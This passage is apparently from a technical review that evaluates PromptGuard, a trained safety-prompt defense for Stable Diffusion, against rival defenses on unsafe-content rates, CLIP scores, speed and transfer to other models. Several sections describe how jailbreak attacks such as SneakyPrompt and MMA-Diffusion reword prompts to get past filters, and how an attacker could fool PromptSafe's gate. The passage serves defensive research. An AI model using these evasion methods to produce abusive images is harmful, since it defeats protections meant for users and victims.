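The CLIP score compares CLIP's vector for the prompt with its vector for the picture. PromptGuard lowers it by 0.56, slightly more than the "within 0.5" that Yuan and colleagues state. Stable Diffusion v2.1, SafeGen and the built-in filter all score higher than PromptGuard, although the paper says that PromptGuard scores higher than the other protection methods. But those three let through far more unsafe content on average. UCE, the only other method that comes close to PromptGuard on safety, lowers the score by 1.17, about twice as much. PromptGuard therefore has the better balance of safety and CLIP score.

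An average loss of 0.56 is small, but the loss could be larger on a few kinds of prompt. For instance, the sexual token was trained on pairs whose safe picture always showed a fully dressed person, so it might add clothing to pictures of surfers and swimmers. The paper does not break the score down by subject.

LPIPS is of little use here. It measures how different two pictures look, and the authors compared each generated picture with the original COCO photograph for its caption. A short caption can fit countless different pictures, so even the undefended model scores 0.637. All nine systems fall between 0.625 and 0.655. When the authors varied λ, the political token that lowered the CLIP score to 22.29 raised LPIPS only to 0.652. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026), a paper on another defense, reports the same pattern on COCO prompts, with 0.78 for the original model and 0.80 for SLD max.

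A more useful test would generate each picture twice from the same caption and the same starting noise, once with the safety prompt and once without. Any difference between the two pictures would come from PromptGuard.

Generating an image takes 1.39 seconds with PromptGuard and 1.38 seconds without a defense. The difference is well within the variation between runs. This is expected because the safety tokens only replace padding.

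According to the paper's abstract, PromptGuard is 3.8 times faster than earlier content moderation methods. That figure matches the average time of the four moderation baselines (the built-in filter, SLD strong, SLD max and POSI), 5.33 seconds, divided by PromptGuard's 1.39 seconds. But the average doesn't describe any of the baselines well, because the filter is exactly as fast as PromptGuard and the other three take between 4.4 and 5.1 times as long.

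The first version of the paper claimed a 7.8-fold speedup. The current timings don't support that figure, because even SLD max, the slowest system, takes only 5.1 times as long as PromptGuard. The 7.8 presumably came from earlier timings, since replaced, in which the rival systems were slower.

UCE's time of 6.03 seconds is also misleading, because UCE adds no work during generation and should run at about the speed of the original model. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that UCE's code does not use the optimized Diffusers library and that the comparison is not fully fair. The speed figures therefore don't help in choosing between PromptGuard and UCE, which are better compared on unsafe content and picture quality.

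## Jailbreak prompts, other image models and a successor

### Ready-made jailbreak prompts

Yuan and colleagues also tested PromptGuard on prompts from two jailbreak attacks. SneakyPrompt automatically rewords a request until it passes a safety filter, substituting either ordinary words or made-up ones. MMA-Diffusion also relies on made-up words, and the MMA-Diffusion prompts in the test came from a public set about nudity.

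The table shows the unsafe ratio in percent, with the first classifier before the slash and LlavaGuard after it.

| System | MMA-Diffusion | SneakyPrompt, ordinary words | SneakyPrompt, made-up words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense (v1.4) | 82.91 / 82.91 | 52.26 / 53.27 | 46.23 / 53.77 | 60.47 / 63.32 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 33.67 / 33.17 | 35.68 / 42.21 | 29.65 / 41.21 | 33.00 / 38.86 |
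| UCE | 11.06 / 17.59 | 3.02 / 9.05 | 4.02 / 11.56 | 6.03 / 12.73 |
| SafeGen | 6.53 / 7.04 | 15.08 / 21.61 | 13.57 / 20.10 | 11.73 / 16.25 |
| Built-in filter | 24.12 / 24.12 | 20.10 / 20.60 | 20.10 / 24.62 | 21.44 / 23.11 |
| SLD strong | 68.34 / 64.32 | 25.63 / 21.11 | 23.62 / 21.61 | 39.20 / 35.69 |
| SLD max | 55.78 / 52.26 | 23.62 / 17.09 | 15.58 / 13.07 | 31.66 / 27.47 |
| POSI | 29.15 / 30.65 | 31.66 / 34.17 | 25.13 / 29.65 | 28.65 / 31.49 |
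| PromptGuard | 5.53 / 9.55 | 0.00 / 0.50 | 1.51 / 1.01 | 2.35 / 3.69 |

PromptGuard has the lowest average rate of unsafe pictures on both classifiers. The paper also claims that it beats every rival under every attack, but SafeGen does better against MMA-Diffusion on LlavaGuard. The percentages are all consistent with sets of 199 prompts and one picture per prompt. If so, the first classifier flagged 11 of PromptGuard's MMA-Diffusion pictures as unsafe and 13 of SafeGen's, while LlavaGuard flagged 19 and 14, so the two methods perform about equally well against this attack. The 0.00% result could also occur with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, since 199 attempts might still produce no unsafe pictures.

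These prompts mostly test PromptGuard on sexual content, where it is strongest. The MMA-Diffusion prompts ask for nudity, and the SneakyPrompt prompts probably ask for sexual content too, since they come from the same study as NSFW-200, the source of the sexual prompts in the main test. The results therefore provide little evidence of how PromptGuard handles disguised requests for violent or political pictures.

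Yuan and colleagues take the results as a sign that the tokens have learned "robust, high-level safety representations". There is a simpler explanation for at least part of the effect. PromptGuard has no text filter, so hiding a word from a filter doesn't help the attacker. Disguising a request can also make it less likely to produce an unsafe picture. Without a defense, the SneakyPrompt prompts produced unsafe pictures about half the time, compared with 71% for the plain sexual prompts.

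Jailbreak prompts can also be fragile. *DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) added random text to the end of 340 jailbreak prompts that had produced nudity on Stable Diffusion v1.4, and only 73.2% still did. Some of the rest may have failed by chance, but almost any suffix seems to break some of these prompts. PromptGuard removed 93% of the unsafe MMA-Diffusion pictures on the first classifier, far more than random text would. Still, a random suffix would have been a useful control in the PromptGuard paper, and easy to run.

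*PromptSafe*, a later paper by another group, repeated part of the test. MMA-Diffusion prompts produced unsafe images 88.0% of the time without a defense and 3.0% with PromptGuard. The table's figures for rival defenses also look sound. Zhang and colleagues used a different detector on 812 MMA-Diffusion prompts and measured 52.5% for SLD max, close to the table's 55.78%.

### Attackers who adapt

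None of these tests seems to use prompts optimized against PromptGuard. The MMA-Diffusion prompts came from a public set. Yuan and colleagues reproduced SneakyPrompt but do not say which safeguard they ran it against, and the matching counts suggest that every system received the same prompts. The results therefore show resistance to ready-made jailbreaks, which is useful because many users will only copy prompts they find online.

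A more determined attacker would search for prompts that still produce unsafe images with the safety tokens in place. The tokens and Stable Diffusion v1.4 are public, so the attacker could search on a private copy without the provider noticing. A provider could make this harder by training its own tokens and keeping them secret, although prompts found on the public version might still work.

PromptGuard's performance against jailbreak prompts is hard to predict, because defenses that stop one attack often fail against another. Zhang and colleagues tested two defenses that change the model's weights, RECE and ESD. Against Ring-A-Bell, an attack that builds prompts around an unsafe concept, RECE let through 3.2% and ESD 23.2%. ESD did better against MMA-Diffusion, letting through 6.2% compared with 32.0% for RECE. The obvious next test would be to run PromptGuard against an attack designed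 for protected models, such as UnlearnDiffAtk or Prompting4Debugging.

### Moving to other image models

Without retraining, the tokens lower Stable Diffusion v1.5's average unsafe ratio from 39.13% to 5.53%, and its ratio on sexual prompts from 71.67% to 0.83%. This is an easy test because v1.5 has the same text encoder as the model the tokens were trained on, and both models come from further training of the same earlier version on the same dataset.

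A safety token is a point in one text encoder's embedding space, so a model with a different encoder generally needs new tokens. Yuan and colleagues trained new safety tokens against sexual content for two models from 2023, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DeepFloyd IF. SDXL has a larger U-Net and a second text encoder, and DeepFloyd IF uses Google's T5. The table shows the unsafe ratio in percent on sexual prompts, with the Stable Diffusion v1.4 token for comparison.

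| λ | v1.4 | SDXL | DeepFloyd IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No token | 71.17 | 51.00 | 45.00 |
| 0.1 | 38.50 | 47.00 | 41.00 |
| 0.2 | 20.00 | 44.00 | 38.00 |
| 0.3 | 18.50 | 28.00 | 25.50 |
| 0.4 | 12.00 | 23.50 | 24.00 |
| 0.5 | 30.50 | 35.50 | 21.50 |
| 0.6 | 9.00 | 34.50 | 36.50 |
| 0.7 | 3.50 | 42.50 | 39.00 |

The best token removes 54% of the unsafe pictures on SDXL and 52% on DeepFloyd IF, while a single sexual token at λ = 0.4 removes 83% on v1.4. Even the figures for the newer models are probably a little high, since they are the best of seven settings on what seem to be the same test prompts.

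PromptGuard recommends a λ of 0.6 to 0.7. That advice does not suit SDXL or DeepFloyd IF either, because the token does very little on them at 0.7. An operator who followed it on SDXL would still get unsafe pictures from 42.5% of sexual prompts.

SDXL's second encoder may be part of the problem. Yuan and colleagues do not say whether they trained a vector for each encoder or for only one. If they trained only one, the other encoder would pass on the unsafe request without a safety token. This wouldn't explain the result for DeepFloyd IF, which has a single encoder and did no better.

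The paper concludes that the results "highlight the versatility" of PromptGuard and its "consistent effectiveness". "Versatility" is fair in that the training method runs on quite different models. "Consistent effectiveness" is too strong, because the method nearly eliminates sexual pictures on one model but only halves them on two others. The paper reports no CLIP scores for the new models, so we don't know how the tokens affect harmless pictures there. More training steps or a full set of four tokens might help, as both did on v1.4, but the paper tests neither on these models.

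All the image models in the paper date from 2022 or 2023. *PromptGuard* says its method should remain usable because future models will probably still have text encoders. This seems right, and *InGuard* (2026), a defense from Alibaba, shows that working on the encoder's output can help with current open models such as Qwen-Image and FLUX.2. InGuard uses that output to grade each prompt, then blocks the worst prompts, adjusts the vectors of risky ones and leaves the rest unchanged. A detector then checks the unfinished picture and can stop the generation. On Alibaba's own benchmark, 97.9% to 98.8% of results were safe. That figure is for the full three-stage system, so it doesn't show how well PromptGuard's four fixed vectors would do.

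A test of PromptGuard on current models would also need new prompts. *InGuard* found that MMA-Diffusion prompts produced pornographic images only 1.24% to 25.53% of the time on five undefended models, probably because the attack's creators had tuned the prompts to older models. Prompts that an AI model wrote to describe real images produced pornographic images 30.50% to 76.92% of the time. An unsafe ratio of 5% on MMA-Diffusion prompts is impressive for Stable Diffusion v1.4, but Stable Diffusion 3 gets about the same ratio with no defense, according to Zhang and colleagues.

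### Image models that accept a system prompt

Lumina-Image 2.0, an open model from 2025, is one of the newer image models that accept a system prompt. It uses a language model as its text encoder, and its pipeline in the Diffusers library places the system prompt before the user's text. The default system prompt describes an assistant that makes superior images closely matching the user's text.

An operator could write a safety rule there instead, but it might not work. The language model in Lumina-Image 2.0 only turns text into vectors and does not screen requests. Unless the training included safety rules, "do not draw nudity" could still make nudity more likely, as it could in v1.4. Zheng and colleagues found that even chatbots follow written safety prompts unevenly.

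Newer models weaken the claim that operators have nowhere to put a standing instruction, but trained vectors may still work better than written ones. Researchers could test this by comparing the pictures such a model produces with a written safety rule, with a trained safety prompt, and with neither.

### Who can enforce it

A provider can enforce PromptGuard on its own servers, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave out the safety tokens, however much the tokens improve. This gives people who want to make abusive pictures a reason to run a model themselves.

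For that case, the protection has to be in the weights. Yuan and colleagues mention Patronus, a 2025 method by Xinfeng Li and others for defending against attackers with full access to the model. They describe it as combining moderation inside the model with a hardening of its safety training. Even a perfect version would protect only models released after it, because unprotected copies of v1.4 are already widespread.

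A business that builds an app on another company's closed image service can't add the tokens. Zhang and colleagues designed DiSCO for this situation. When a detector flags a picture as unsafe, DiSCO searches for ordinary words to add to the prompt, comparing the resulting pictures with 25 safe and 25 unsafe examples. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, it lowered the success rate of MMA-Diffusion prompts only from 76.7% to 50.6%, and each search takes 180 trial pictures. The business could instead withhold the flagged picture, so DiSCO is mainly useful when a safe replacement is worth the wait.

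### PromptSafe

*PromptSafe*, which Zonglei Jing and others published in August 2025, keeps the trained safety prompt but criticizes two aspects of PromptGuard. It argues that PromptGuard needs pairs of images, which take time and storage to prepare, and that it applies the safety prompt at the same strength to every user prompt, which needlessly degrades harmless images.

To avoid image pairs, Jing and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite unsafe prompts into safe ones and kept 572 pairs of prompts. Training starts from random noise instead of a picture. The U-Net estimates the noise for the unsafe prompt, for its safe rewrite, and for the unsafe prompt with the soft prompt in front. Let d_safe be the squared distance from the last estimate to the one for the rewrite, and d_unsafe its squared distance to the one for the plain unsafe prompt. The loss is

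L = max(0, d_safe − d_unsafe + M)

where M is a fixed margin. The loss reaches zero once the estimate is closer to the safe one by at least M, and training on that example then stops. A soft prompt also gains nothing by increasing both distances equally, which PromptGuard's loss favors when λ is above 0.5. A second loss keeps the soft prompt from changing the estimate for the safe rewrite. This looks like a real improvement, because the rewrites are harmless prompts that lie close to unsafe ones, where a safety prompt is most likely to overreach.

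The answer to the second objection is a gate, a small classifier that reads the prompt and gives it a toxicity score γ between 0 and 1. PromptSafe multiplies the soft prompt by this score:

v′ = γ · v

A clearly unsafe prompt gets nearly the full vector v, and a harmless one gets a vector close to zero. In the paper's test, the average score was 0.99 for malicious prompts and 0.07 for benign ones.

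Jing and colleagues then tested both methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4. In the table, the unsafe ratio is in percent, and the last three columns are CLIP scores on three sets of benign prompts.

| System | Average unsafe ratio | COCO 2017 | COCO 2014 | T2I-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 38.19 | 26.56 | 26.44 | 26.74 |
| PromptGuard | 6.22 | 25.75 | 25.36 | 25.66 |
| PromptSafe | 2.36 | 26.30 | 25.79 | 26.30 |

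The 6.22% for PromptGuard is close to the 5.84% that Yuan and colleagues reported, which supports the main safety result. But they reported a loss in CLIP score of only 0.56, while Jing and colleagues measured 0.81 on COCO 2017 and 1.08 on each of the other two sets. Jing and colleagues may have tested older tokens, because PromptSafe appeared before the current version of the PromptGuard paper. Even so, PromptGuard probably degrades harmless pictures more than its paper suggests.

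PromptSafe scores better than PromptGuard in every column, but two of its design choices favor it in these tests. Jing and colleagues kept a rewrite for training only if the resulting picture passed a safety checker, and that checker comes from the same study as the classifier that later scored the systems. They also trained the gate on benign captions from COCO 2017, the source of the main benign test. PromptSafe's CLIP loss is only 0.26 on COCO 2017, against 0.65 on COCO 2014 and 0.44 on T2I-Eval. It still does better than PromptGuard on those other two sets, so the overlap with COCO 2017 doesn't fully explain its advantage on benign prompts.

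The objection about image pairs is weaker. Jing and colleagues report that PromptGuard's data took 1,400 seconds (about 23 minutes) to prepare, which an operator does only once. They give 12 seconds for PromptSafe, but that covers only the rewriting. Their filter also needs an image from every rewrite, and at their reported speed of 0.58 seconds per image, generating the 572 they kept would take another five and a half minutes. The better argument for PromptSafe is that its filter is automatic, whereas Yuan and colleagues inspected their image pairs by hand, which neither count includes.

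The objection about equal strength is fair, since PromptGuard does make harmless pictures match their prompts less well. But PromptSafe needs a gate much more, because its soft prompt seems too strong to use on every picture. Without the gate, PromptSafe's CLIP score fell to 22.55 in a test of its sexual-content model, far below any score from PromptGuard's joined tokens.

The gate also brings back a classifier that reads the prompt, which is the kind of component jailbreak prompts are meant to fool. Jing and colleagues tested this by altering the text encoder's summary of each prompt to mislead the gate. Its accuracy on malicious prompts fell from 99.13% to 69.63%, and PromptSafe's unsafe ratio rose from 6.25% to 11.00%. The 6.25% is higher than 2.36% because this test used a different training setup. The CLIP score on benign prompts also fell, from 26.10 to 24.59, as the gate began to classify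 harmless prompts as toxic.

This attack is stronger than anything an ordinary user could do, because it changes the encoder's numbers directly instead of the words. With ready-made MMA-Diffusion prompts, PromptSafe let through 1.5% and PromptGuard 3.0%, probably a difference of three pictures. I expect a provider would do better with PromptSafe on current evidence, but PromptGuard has no gate that an attacker could switch off. A provider could get some of both advantages by setting a minimum for γ, so that an attacker who fooled the gate would weaken the soft prompt without removing it.
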